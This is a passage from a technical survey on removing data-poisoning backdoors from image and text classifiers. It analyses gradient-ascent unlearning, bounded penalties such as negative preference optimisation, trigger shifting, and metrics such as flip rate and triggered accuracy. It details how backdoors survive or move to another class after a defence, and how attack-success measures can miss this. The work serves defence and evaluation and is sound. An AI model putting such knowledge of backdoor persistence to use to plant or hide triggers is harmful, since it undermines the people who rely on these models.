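More generally, with λ at 1, the objective favours misclassifying a group of clean samples whenever the group makes up a larger share of the suspected set than of the trusted set. If 1% of the whole dataset is suspected, flagging 2% of one kind of frog photograph is enough. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a closely related result for a linear classifier in which each group of samples has its own weight. Their objective includes a small penalty on squared weights, and they solve for the points where its gradient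 is zero. A group's weight is positive, which means correct predictions, if the group makes up a larger share of the trusted set than of the suspected set, and negative if the reverse is true. Retraining without the suspected samples would keep the weight positive in both cases. Their proof replaces cross-entropy with an exponential loss to make the equations solvable, so the sizes of their weights don't carry over to ordinary classifiers, but the threshold is the same.

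In an extreme case, nobody has poisoned the dataset and the suspected set is drawn from it at random. Any fixed model then has the same expected loss on the trusted and suspected sets. With λ at 1, the two terms cancel on average, so training can use only the chance difference between the two samples. Real detection methods do not flag samples at random. A method that flags those with the lowest loss would probably concentrate its mistakes on a few kinds of easy image, and those groups would exceed the threshold.

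Reducing λ protects clean samples that are wrongly flagged, but it can also leave the backdoor in place. At λ = 1/99, every sample in the example has equal weight, so a group of clean samples is safe as long as fewer than half of them are flagged. But suppose the defender isolates only 500 of 5,000 poisoned images, and the trigger makes all 5,000 look alike to the classifier. The 4,500 missed images then have a combined weight of 0.091 in favour of the attacker's label, while the 500 suspected ones have a combined weight of λ against it. At λ = 1/99, or about 0.010, the objective favours keeping the backdoor. The defender needs λ above 0.091, and at that value each wrongly suspected image has as much weight as about nine trusted ones. The fewer poisoned images the defender finds, the larger λ must be and the more harm each false positive can do.

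This is a worst case, because a classifier can usually distinguish two frog photographs to some extent. It may learn to reject the suspected frog as an exception and still recognise the others. How much this harms recognition of the others depends on the features the images share, which the formula doesn't include.

### Diverging loss, growing parameters and lost accuracy

Researchers often describe the failures of gradient ascent as instability or collapse. These words can mean that the loss on suspected samples rises without limit, that the parameters keep growing, or that accuracy on clean samples falls. Any of these can make the others more likely, but they do not always occur together.

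A diverging loss does not have to reduce clean accuracy. In the scaling example, the loss goes to infinity while every prediction stays the same. Clean accuracy can also stay the same when ascent acts on a single feature. If a classifier has one feature that is positive when the trigger is present and zero otherwise, lowering the weight between this feature and the target class can make the loss on poisoned samples arbitrarily large without changing the logits for clean images. Real networks seldom separate the trigger so neatly, which is one reason long ascent does harm in practice.

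The defender wants a high loss on poisoned samples, but the penalty keeps changing the shared parameters after a higher loss has stopped helping. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives an example from CLIP, a public image-and-text model. Gradient ascent on genuine triggered examples removed backdoors well, even those from an attack designed to resist removal, but performance got worse when training continued. With reconstructed triggers, ascent often removed the backdoor and then substantially reduced clean accuracy.

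Garg and colleagues prove that the loss can go to infinity only if the logits do too. If the features entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit. If they do not, the gradient for those weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. These results concern only the limit, however. A loss of 20 needs a gap of only about 20 between two logits, which a network may reach with ordinary weights.

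Growing parameters also do not prove that the penalty is growing without limit. A classifier that gets every training sample right can always reduce its ordinary cross-entropy loss a little more by scaling up its last layer, so ordinary training has no finite best set of weights either. But that loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the probabilities of the correct classes approach 1. In a linear classifier, the weights then grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas under gradient ascent they grow in proportion to the number of steps.

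Clean accuracy can also fall while the suspected loss is still small. With two classes, the prediction for a wrongly suspected frog image changes once the probability of "frog" drops below one half, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.69. Predictions also change for any trusted frog images that the classifier treats in the same way. Capping the suspected loss at 5 or 10 would not prevent this, because the predictions change well before the loss reaches the cap. Defenders have to measure clean accuracy on samples whose labels they trust.

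### What real training changes

The scaling argument concerns a limit that no training run reaches. How much the loss on the suspected samples grows in a run depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the depth of the network. When only a linear last layer changes, this loss grows at most in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps, so Anti-Backdoor Learning's low learning rate and short final stage do restrain that growth.

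Growth can be much faster if several layers train together. Suppose the gap between the highest label score and a suspected label's score is the product u·v of two parameters in different layers. Once p is close to zero, an ascent step with learning rate η adds about η·v to u and η·u to v. If u and v are equal, each is multiplied by about 1 + η at every step, so both grow exponentially. With η at 0.1, 100 steps would make each nearly 14,000 times larger.

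Garg and colleagues observed rapid growth of this sort in a language model, Phi-1.5, even with a trusted term. They trained small sets of added weights to make the model forget some fictional authors. Over 1,000 steps, the size of the gradient reached about 100,000. When they passed the added weights through a sine function, which keeps them within fixed limits, the size of the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100.

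The 1 − p calculation describes plain gradient steps, but many researchers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. As Zhang and colleagues point out, multiplying the entire loss by a constant then barely changes the steps. Under pure ascent, Adam can therefore turn the tiny gradient from an intact backdoor into steps of normal size, and the slow start in the two-class example may largely disappear. With both terms present, the steps depend on the size of the suspected samples' gradient relative to that of the trusted samples, and the imbalance described above remains.

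Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to a standard size. If one sits just before the last layer and its scaling parameters are fixed, the features stay bounded, so larger weights in earlier layers can't inflate the logits, though larger weights in the last layer still can. To prevent this entirely, a classifier would have to limit the logits themselves. If every logit had to lie between −c and c, the loss could not exceed 2c + ln C, where C is the number of classes.

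Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also restrains the last layer. Suppose the objective includes (ρ/2) times the sum of the squared last-layer weights. Under scaling, this term grows with s², while cross-entropy grows only with s, so a minimum exists as long as the features are bounded, though it may be at a very large s. With λ at 1, an average gap of 1, squared weights that add up to 1 before scaling, and ρ at 0.0005, the minimum is near s = 2,000, where the suspected loss is also about 2,000. In a network without normalisation or added constants, there may be no minimum even with weight decay, because multiplying the weights of three layers by c multiplies the logits by c³ but the squared weights only by c².

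When Zhang and colleagues tested ascent on a language model in 2024, the model collapsed even though they used weight decay. The decay was probably too weak to prevent this. With a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW's decay shrinks each weight by at most one ten-millionth of its value per step. In 2025, Garg and colleagues still listed as an open question whether an explicit penalty on the weights could stabilise training with both terms.

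The scaling argument assumes that the classifier can satisfy both terms at once, and the frog example assumes that it cannot distinguish the trusted samples from the suspected ones at all. When the two sets overlap only partly, the trusted term may offset the penalty enough for training to settle at a finite loss. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility for language models in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, where the text to be forgotten shares many phrases with the text to be kept. They had to assume such a balance for the two-part objective. They could not derive it, because the gradient from the ascent term does not fade and the gradient from the trusted term might never match it.

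Their tests were consistent with that assumption for models with one and three billion parameters, which ended training with the forgotten answers only moderately suppressed. At eight billion parameters, the same objective pushed those answers slightly below their level in a model that had never seen them. The eight-billion-parameter model also lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

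## Mathematical analysis of logarithmic terms that restrain the penalty

Gradient ascent on a suspected label produces the largest gradients after the model has stopped predicting that label. A suitably placed logarithm can make these gradients shrink, but "a logarithmic term" can refer to at least four different losses. Some of them bound the objective from below, while one only slows its decrease.

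Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a suspected sample's label. Plain ascent minimises ln p, which is minus the cross-entropy loss. If a defence minimises some other function g(p) instead, a descent step lowers the label's logit by the learning rate times

g′(p) · p(1 − p)

where g′(p) is the slope of g, and p(1 − p) measures how fast p changes with the logit. For plain ascent the slope is 1/p, so the push is 1 − p. For the push to fade as p falls, the slope has to grow more slowly than 1/p.

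Whatever g is, the other classes' logits rise by the same total amount, split in proportion to their current probabilities. For a single sample, these losses therefore change the size of each step on the logits but not its direction.

### A constant inside the logarithm

In CLIP-Guided Defense, Xu and colleagues minimise ln(p + ε) on the suspected samples. They add the small constant ε for numerical stability. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to zero once the label's logit is roughly 100 below the highest one, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But ε also gives the penalty a lower limit, ln ε, and changes the push to

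p(1 − p)/(p + ε)

While p is much larger than ε, this is almost the same as 1 − p. The push falls to about a half when p equals ε, and to about 1% when p is a hundredth of ε. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a typical size for a stabilising constant, the restraint begins only when the suspected loss reaches about 18, long after the prediction has changed. To restrain the penalty early enough to matter, a defender would need an ε of something like 0.01, which takes effect at a loss of about 4.6.

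The distillation term, which pulls the classifier's probabilities on suspected samples towards CLIP's, has only a fiftieth of the penalty's weight, so without ε the penalty would overpower it at every value of p. Even a tiny ε lets the two balance when p is about ε·c/50, where c is the probability that CLIP gives to the label. The other classes' probabilities then have the same proportions as CLIP's.

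This solution is finite, but it rejects the label even if CLIP is confident that the label is right. Distillation alone therefore can't protect a false positive. The protection has to come from similar images in the trusted set, each with 40 times the weight of a suspected image.

### Penalising −ln(1 − p)

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed a different loss to stop language models repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty of −ln(1 − p) on words that had already appeared, where p is the probability of using the word again.

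In a classifier, 1 − p is the combined probability of every class except the suspected label. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), is therefore the cross-entropy for the statement "this label is wrong". It cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as p goes to zero. Its slope with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so the gradient on the suspected label's logit is p. This gradient is strong while the backdoor is intact and fades as the model stops predicting the label, whereas under plain gradient ascent it grows.

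With this penalty, both parts of the objective are ordinary losses that cannot go below zero. In the road-sign example, where scaling up the logits under plain ascent made the objective fall without limit, the total now starts at 0.69 with λ at 1 and drops to 0.013 when the logits are multiplied by 5. Further scaling can lower it by at most 0.013, whereas under plain ascent, going from 5 to 20 times the original logits would lower the objective by another 15.

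Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, applied a version of this loss to image classifiers. They minimise −ln(1 − p + ε), adding ε to avoid very large gradients when p is close to 1. Without ε, the slope with respect to p is large there (1,000 at p = 0.999), but the gradient with respect to the logit multiplies that slope by p(1 − p) and so never exceeds 1. The constant still prevents the logarithm of zero, but it also weakens the gradient for very confident predictions. With ε at 0.001, the logit gradient at p = 0.999 is about 0.5 instead of 1.

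They also add a term for the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability. For poisoned samples they want low entropy, so that the classifier commits to some other class. (The formula as printed needs a positive weight for this, although the text specifies a negative one.)

In a 2023 test, labels were swapped between pairs of similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, and the model then unlearned exactly the mislabelled images. With 25,000 of the 50,000 labels wrong, unlearning raised accuracy from 45.36% to 83.12%, compared with 86.86% for a model trained without those images. With 5,000 wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 86.07% to 87.95%, compared with 89.81% for a model trained without the mislabelled images.

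This is only indirect evidence about backdoors. The attack had no trigger, the suspected set had no errors, and the method restricted the direction of each step instead of training on a trusted set. Backdoor research since then has usually used negative preference optimisation as the bounded alternative to gradient ascent. No published work seems to have tested −ln(1 − p) combined with a trusted loss against triggers yet.

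### Taking the logarithm of the loss

A defender could also leave the cross-entropy loss ℓ = −ln p unchanged and minimise −ln ℓ. No published backdoor defence appears to use this penalty, so its behaviour here is derived mathematically and has not been confirmed by tests.

The push is (1 − p)/ℓ. When p is close to 1, ℓ is almost equal to 1 − p, so the push is close to 1 and the slow start of plain ascent disappears. When p is small, the push is about 1/ℓ, which falls gradually as the loss rises. The penalty has no lower limit. It is −2.3 at a loss of 10 and −6.9 at a loss of 1,000.

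With the logarithmic term, if gradient steps acted directly on the logits, the loss would eventually grow with the square root of the number of steps instead of linearly. In the two-layer example, where plain ascent makes the parameters grow exponentially, the gap between the logits would grow by the same amount at every step.

The logarithm also makes weight decay much more effective. With the numbers from the earlier weight-decay example, the minimum moves from a scale of about 2,000 to about 45. A minimum exists even for three layers without normalisation, because the logarithm turns a gap that grows as c³ into a penalty that changes only as 3 ln c.

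Taking the logarithm of each sample's loss has a different effect from taking the logarithm of the average loss. Suppose a batch has one poisoned sample at p = 0.999 and another at p = 0.001. Taking the logarithm of each loss gives pushes of 1.00 and 0.14, so the sample that the model has not yet unlearned gets the larger push. Taking the logarithm of the average loss gives 0.0003 and 0.29. This slows unlearning across the whole batch but, like plain ascent, still gives the larger push to the sample that needs no more unlearning.

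### Negative preference optimisation

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to unlearning by keeping only the rejected answers. For a classifier, their loss on a suspected sample is

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to the label, and β is a positive number that sets how soon the restraint begins. Papers usually write the same quantity as −(2/β) · ln σ(−β ln(p/p₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function. Its lower limit is zero, and the push is

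(1 − p) · 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β)

The fraction equals 1 at the start of unlearning, when p = p₀, so the first step is the same as in plain ascent. As p falls, the fraction shrinks towards zero.

With β at 1, the loss equals 2 ln(p + p₀) minus a constant. This is twice the penalty in CLIP-Guided Defense with ε set to p₀, so the restraint starts as soon as the probability falls below its original value, not when it reaches a tiny constant. Zhang and colleagues proved that the gradient approaches that of plain ascent as β approaches zero. A small β therefore delays the restraint. With β at 0.1 and p₀ near 1, the gradient falls to a tenth of plain ascent's only when the suspected loss reaches about 29.

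They also proved that in the two-class linear classifier, where plain ascent changes the samples' logits in proportion to the number of steps, the change under negative preference optimisation grows only with the logarithm of that number. This is because the updates shrink in proportion to p^β, so each additional unit of loss takes e^β times as many steps as the previous one, or 2.7 times as many when β is 1. The parameters still do not converge to finite values, just as in ordinary cross-entropy training.

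The theorem covers only plain gradient steps on the suspected samples alone. Adam's rescaling of the updates can partly undo the restraint if the suspected samples provide the only gradient. The 2024 experiments on language models used AdamW but were still more stable with the new loss. In a test of making Llama 2 forget 1% of a set of fictional authors, plain ascent gave its best result at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated rapidly, while the result from negative preference optimisation levelled off and stayed there.

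A later paper on language models, *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), also attributes the method's stability to its lower bound. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues and Chapagain and colleagues each tested the method as a comparison for removing backdoors from text classifiers.

### How the pushes compare

The table gives the push on the suspected label's logit at four probabilities, taking p₀ as 0.999 for negative preference optimisation (NPO).

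| Minimised loss | Lower limit | p = 0.999 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln p (plain ascent) | none | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| ln(p + ε), ε = 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| −ln ℓ | none | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.391 | 0.145 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.164 | 0.002 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.483 | 0.797 | 0.667 |

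With ε at 10⁻⁸, the second row would match plain ascent to three decimal places. NPO has a lower limit for any β, but with β at 0.1 its gradient at p = 0.001 is still more than four times as large as that of −ln ℓ, which has no lower limit. Over a training run of ordinary length, the point at which the gradient fades can matter more than whether the penalty has a lower limit.

The values in the left-hand column affect how quickly a defence can remove a backdoor. In the two-class example, plain ascent needs roughly 500 steps to reach p = 0.5, and adding ε or using NPO makes little difference. With −ln(1 − p) or −ln ℓ, four steps are enough.

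The losses then separate in the other direction. After another 10,000 steps, the loss on the suspected samples would be about 20,000 under plain ascent, 200 under −ln ℓ, 83 under NPO with β = 0.1, 15 with ε = 0.01, and 10 or 11 under −ln(1 − p) or NPO with β = 1.

The term −ln(1 − p) acts early and then fades, so it looks like the best choice on these figures, but it pushes just as hard at first on a clean sample that the defender has flagged by mistake. If the classifier gives a correctly labelled frog image a probability of 0.999, plain ascent barely lowers that probability at first, whereas −ln(1 − p) pushes it down at almost full strength. A trusted frog image with the same probability pushes back with only 0.001 times its weight.

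### When trusted and suspected samples conflict

Take again the frog photographs that the classifier cannot tell apart, with a combined weight of a for the trusted ones and b for those wrongly suspected. Under plain ascent the heavier side wins outright. With −ln(1 − p), the objective is

−a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p)

The trusted photographs push the logit up by a(1 − p) and the suspected ones push it down by b·p. These are equal at p = a/(a + b). The same method gives a best value of p for each of the other losses:

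| Minimised penalty | b = a/2 | b = a | b = 2a | b = 10a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln p (plain ascent) | 1 | any value | towards 0 | towards 0 |
| ln(p + ε), ε = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| −ln ℓ | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.00005 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.053 |

The penalty −ln ℓ therefore also leads to a finite compromise here, at p = e^(−b/a), even though it has no lower limit. As the suspected loss rises, the penalty's push weakens while the trusted loss's push approaches full strength, and the two eventually balance. A lower limit is enough to keep the objective from falling forever, but a conflict like this one can have a finite solution without it.

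Because −ln(1 − p) leads to a compromise probability, small errors in the weights have much less effect. In the earlier example with one suspected frog, increasing the number of similar trusted frogs from 98 to 100 moves the best probability only from 0.497 to 0.503, instead of from 0 to 1.

Those probabilities still fall on opposite sides of one half, however, so in a two-class problem the classifier starts to misclassify the frogs at the same balance of weights as under plain ascent. With ten classes, a probability of one third can keep "frog" in first place only if no other class has more than a third. In the two-class case, NPO with β at 1 tolerates a larger suspected weight than plain ascent does, and the prediction changes only when that weight exceeds 1.5 times the trusted weight. The penalty −ln ℓ tolerates less, with a threshold of 0.69 times the trusted weight.

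A finite compromise also leaves some of the backdoor in place when the defender has missed poisoned samples. In the earlier example, 4,500 missed images had a combined weight of 0.091 in favour of the attacker's label. Under −ln(1 − p), the optimal probability for that label is 0.091/(0.091 + λ). With λ at 1 this is 8.3%, too low for the classifier to predict the label. With λ at 0.01 it is 90%, so the backdoor survives. A bounded penalty therefore still needs a large enough λ to outweigh the missed samples.

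### Limits without a logarithm

The simplest alternative is a cap that stops ascent once a sample's loss reaches a fixed value. The push stays at 1 − p up to the cap and is zero beyond it. To guarantee that the classifier no longer predicts the attacker's label, the cap should be above ln C, where C is the number of classes, because a label with a probability below 1/C cannot be the most probable. For ten classes, ln C is 2.30.

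The threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used to isolate samples in Anti-Backdoor Learning would therefore be too low for removal.

Instead of a fixed cap, a defence could use the rule from Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY, which applies ascent to a sample only while the model predicts its label. With poisoned samples, this would stop the push once the model favoured another class over the attacker's label. HARVEY's sorting measure, C(1 − p), would also give a bounded penalty if a defender maximised it. The push would then be C·p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, so the slow start would return.

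Another option is to change the target. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that ordinary training works because a low cross-entropy guarantees few errors, and that this relationship no longer holds when training maximises the loss. It proposes a loss that reaches zero only when all the logits are equal. Each class then has a probability of 1/C, and training cannot lower the loss any further. This would only partly repair a backdoor, since the classifier would become undecided about triggered images instead of classifying them correctly. It would also become undecided about clean images flagged by mistake, which is milder than rejecting their correct class.

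Other controls limit the amount of training but leave the penalty itself unbounded. Gradient clipping caps the length of each step but not the distance that many steps can cover. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defends classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, with plain ascent on the 5% of samples that most strongly activate the later layers. It reduces the penalty weight from 10 to 1 over 20 epochs, whether or not the backdoor has already gone. The unlearning rate in Li's method responds to the loss but never falls below a fifth of the ordinary learning rate. The dynamic penalty of Zhao and colleagues reduces the strength of ascent as unlearning proceeds.

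Early stopping can work with any loss, provided the defender knows when to stop. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the best time to stop plain gradient ascent varied between cases with no clear pattern. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues used a stopping rule even with their bounded loss, because they expected unlearning to overfit. They compared accuracy on validation images with accuracy on the images to be forgotten.

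### How much harm a bounded penalty can still do

A lower limit on the penalty also limits how much the trusted loss can rise, provided training ends with a lower objective than it started with. The rise cannot exceed λ times the largest possible fall in the penalty. Plain ascent gives no such guarantee because its penalty can fall without limit. Under −ln(1 − p), the largest possible fall is 6.9 for a backdoor that starts at p = 0.999. Under NPO, it is at most (2/β)·ln 2 when training begins from the backdoored model, which is 1.39 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1.

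These allowances are large. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of 2.30, so with λ at 1 and −ln(1 − p), the guarantee does not rule out a complete loss of accuracy. It is useful only if λ is small. If λ is 0.01 and the trusted loss starts at 0.05, the final trusted loss is at most 0.119 under −ln(1 − p), or 0.064 under NPO with β at 1. A misclassified sample has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so at most 17% of the trusted samples can be misclassified under −ln(1 − p), or 9% under NPO. Real training should do much better than this worst case. But a λ of 0.01 is too small to remove the backdoor in the example with 4,500 missed images.

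The guarantee doesn't extend to triggered inputs. Chapagain and colleagues tested NPO on a Llama 2 classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. After unlearning, the classifier assigned only 6% of triggered reviews from the other class to the target class. But its accuracy on triggered reviews from both classes averaged 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for a model retrained on clean data. The results varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. With a rare word as the trigger, the gap from the retrained model was only 1.1 points. The bounded loss lowered the probability of the attacker's label in both cases, but this did not always restore the right answer.

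Bounding the loss also does not show whether the defender was right to suspect a sample. All four logarithmic losses depend only on the probability the classifier gives the label and, for NPO, on that probability's starting value. If these values are the same for a correctly labelled frog and a frog with a trigger and the label "aeroplane", the gradient on the label's logit is the same for both. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trace the failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the samples to forget and the samples to keep, and a lower limit on the loss does not change that dependence.

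Hoang and colleagues tried to limit the side effects directly. For each layer of the network, they find the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary on the trusted data, and they remove the part of every unlearning step that lies along those directions. The remaining step should have little effect on the layer's output for trusted images. This works best when the trusted data and the data to be unlearned use different features. In the test with swapped labels, the mislabelled cats looked just like the trusted ones, so the researchers had to relax the restriction in the last layer to let the classifier unlearn the wrong labels.

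## Analysis and tests of where the trigger's predictions go

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the attacker's label on a suspected sample. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the other classes gain whatever that label loses, but the penalty doesn't direct the gain to the correct class. Zhao and colleagues identified a failure that can result, which they call trigger shifting. The trigger still controls the prediction after unlearning but leads to a different class.

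### How the runner-up gains

An ascent step raises each of the other logits by the learning rate times that class's current probability, so the class in second place gains most. Suppose a backdoored road-sign classifier sees a stop sign with a sticker, which the attacker labelled "speed limit". The logits are 3 for "speed limit", 1 for "warning" and 0 for "stop". If ascent could change the logits directly, with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities would change like this:

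| Ascent steps | "Speed limit" | "Warning" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.372 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.554 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.770 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.972 | 0.022 |

From the fifth step on, the classifier predicts "warning". The probability of the correct answer, "stop", rises to about 9% and then falls. Each step multiplies the ratio of the probability of "warning" to that of "stop" by e raised to the difference between the two probabilities, so whichever label is more probable always increases its lead. Here the ratio rises from 2.7 to 44 in eight steps.

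A bounded penalty gives the same outcome. On a single sample, the logarithmic losses differ only in step size, so with small steps they all move the predictions along the same path at different speeds. Two steps on −ln(1 − p) bring the probabilities to 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10, close to those plain ascent reaches after five steps. Progress on this loss then slows, but "warning" already has the highest probability.

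If "stop" had started in second place, the same steps would have produced the right answer. The true class may often be second in practice, since the picture still shows a stop sign, and this would help explain why plain ascent sometimes works well. But a defender can't rely on this, because the trigger dominates the features in a backdoored network and so may influence which class comes second as well as which comes first.

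Zhao and colleagues analyse an attacker who adds the trigger to texts from only one class. They argue that the remaining classes compete for the trigger and that training ties it to one of them because it follows the steepest direction. This shift towards one class is probably slower if the attacker poisons samples from many classes, because the next most likely class then varies between samples. But if one class gets slightly ahead on average, its link with the trigger grows faster than the others', which increases its lead.

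### When there are only two classes

With two classes, any probability that a suspected sample's label loses goes to the other class. The penalty −ln(1 − p) is then exactly the cross-entropy loss for the other class, so minimising it is the same as giving each suspected sample the opposite label and training on it normally. Zhao and colleagues state a similar equivalence for plain ascent. More precisely, plain ascent and training towards the other class push the model in the same direction, but with strengths 1 − p and p respectively.

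If an attacker adds a trigger to negative film reviews and labels them positive, penalising the classifier's fit to those labels pushes it towards the correct label, "negative". But because all the reviews with the trigger now count as negative, the classifier can learn that the trigger itself means "negative".

For example, a very simple classifier could add a score c for the review's content to a weight w for the trigger, if the trigger is present, and predict "positive" with probability 1/(1 + e^−(c + w)). Let c be −3 for a negative review and 3 for a positive one, and let the backdoor's weight w be 8.

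| Trigger weight w | Probability of "positive", negative review with trigger | Probability of "positive", positive review with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (backdoor) | 0.993 | nearly 1 |
| 0 (trigger ignored) | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| −6 (trigger shifted) | 0.0001 | 0.047 |

The defender wants w to be zero. But the suspected set contains only negative reviews, whose loss keeps rising as w falls below zero, so ascent pushes w past that point. Once w is below −3, the classifier labels positive reviews negative whenever they contain the trigger. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, plain ascent reaches this threshold in four steps, while the bounded penalty −ln(1 − p) takes nearly 400. Bounding the penalty therefore prevents the objective from diverging but only delays these errors. Clean accuracy doesn't change, because w has no effect on reviews without the trigger.

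Stopping ascent as soon as the classifier rejects the false label would be too early here. The trigger's weight would still be almost 3, enough to make the classifier label a mildly negative review with a content score of −1 as positive. The right stopping point depends on how the classifier would rate the same review without the trigger, which can't be determined from the loss on the suspected sample.

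### Tests that reveal a shift

Attack success rate, which papers on text often call the label flip rate, leaves out triggered inputs from the target class. If predictions on triggered inputs shift completely away from the target class, the rate falls to zero, which is a perfect score. With two classes, this shift harms only inputs from the target class, and the rate excludes all of them.

To detect shifting, Zhao and colleagues insert the trigger into test samples from all classes and compute accuracy against the true labels. Chapagain and colleagues use the same measure, triggered accuracy, and one of their undefended models illustrates how it can reveal a shift that the flip rate misses. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model with 110 million parameters, on poisoned film reviews. It classified every triggered review as positive, so the flip rate was 100% and triggered accuracy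 was 49.9%, the share of reviews that were positive. If unlearning had made it classify every triggered review as negative instead, the flip rate would have dropped to zero while triggered accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Triggered accuracy needs a reference point, because a trigger can make a text harder to classify even for an unpoisoned model. The HiddenKiller attack, for example, rewrites the whole text into a rare sentence structure that serves as the trigger. A Llama 2 model retrained without poison classified 79.0% of the rewritten film reviews correctly, compared with 96.1% when the trigger was a rare word. Both groups therefore report the absolute difference between the defended model's accuracy and a retrained model's, so a defence also scores worse if it is more accurate than the retrained model. In one test on news articles, the retrained model classified 78.3% of triggered articles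 correctly, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning 80.6% and negative preference optimisation 77.4%. Negative preference optimisation got the better score because its accuracy was closer to the retrained model's.

The flip rate and triggered accuracy together can show which class has lower accuracy when the trigger is present. Negative preference optimisation on Llama 2 under HiddenKiller had a 6% flip rate and 66.9% triggered accuracy, as reported earlier. Since the test set has almost equal numbers of negative and positive reviews, the classifier must have got about 94% of the triggered negative reviews right but only about 40% of the positive ones. A shifted trigger would produce this pattern, though the wide variation between the three runs suggests that the trigger shifted much more in some runs than in others.

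A high flip rate can also overstate how much of the backdoor survived. On social media posts rewritten by HiddenKiller, a defended BERT model assigned 47.6% of the posts from outside the target class to that class. But its triggered accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 74.8% for a model trained without the poisoned samples, so the rewriting probably caused most of these errors.

*UPGP* (2026), a defence that restricts ascent to directions with little effect on normal samples, also lowered attack success by more than it raised accuracy on triggered inputs. Across six attacks and two networks, the average attack success rate fell by 96.3 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 83.7. The 12.7-point difference could include predictions that moved to another wrong class, but a classifier also makes ordinary mistakes, so the difference is at best an upper estimate of how many moved.

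Text generators have many more ways to change an answer without losing the backdoor. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a measure that counts a backdoored refusal as cured if the model begins with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The post repeats experiments that disable parts of a model, and sorts the outputs into good, strange, wrong and refused. With this sorting, the measured success of the repair on a Llama 2 chat model fell from 30% to 1%. These repairs did not use gradient ascent, but the example shows that a test for one exact bad output can easily miss its replacement.

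### Robust Gradient Ascent

Zhao and colleagues respond with Robust Gradient Ascent, which combines three terms. The first still raises the loss on poisoned samples, but a dynamic penalty weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. The second is an ordinary loss on trusted data, which preserves clean accuracy. The third is a regularisation term that keeps the model close to a clean base model.

In the film-review example, trusted reviews do not contain the trigger, so the trusted loss has no direct effect on w and the other two terms have to prevent the shift. If the penalty fades before w reaches zero, some of the backdoor remains, and if it fades much later, the trigger's predictions have already shifted.

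The anchor to a clean model could correct some of this error. Suppose it penalises the squared distance between the two models' parameters, which adds a pull of ρ·w towards zero, the value w would have in a model that had never learned the trigger. Against plain ascent at full strength, w would settle near −1/ρ, so ρ would have to be above about one third to keep positive reviews classified correctly. If ascent also fades, even a weak pull eventually brings w back towards zero. The two terms could therefore work better together than either would alone.

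Zhao and colleagues tested the method on BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and Llama 2, using a rare word, fixed phrases and HiddenKiller as triggers. They report strong backdoor removal and high clean accuracy throughout. Chapagain and colleagues later compared existing unlearning methods in 45 settings. Robust Gradient Ascent was best in 38, negative preference optimisation in seven and plain ascent in none. This supports the case for restraining ascent, but they printed results only for the best existing method in each setting, so the table doesn't show how far Robust Gradient Ascent outperformed plain ascent.

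Some results in the table also suggest that some shifting remains. With BERT, film reviews and a fixed phrase as the trigger, Robust Gradient Ascent had a flip rate of only 3.6%, but its triggered accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 89.4% for the retrained model. This implies that it classified 96% of triggered negative reviews correctly but only 73% of positive ones. Some of that imbalance could exist on ordinary reviews too, but the model's accuracy on those was 89.0%, so the trigger accounts for at least part of the drop.

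### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

Chapagain and colleagues object that Robust Gradient Ascent still works by raising a loss and does not directly remove the trigger's influence. Their alternative, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), trains the classifier to give the same output for a text with and without the trigger. It works as follows:

1. A clustering method called CUBE flags suspicious samples in the training data, since texts with a shared trigger tend to form small, tight groups.
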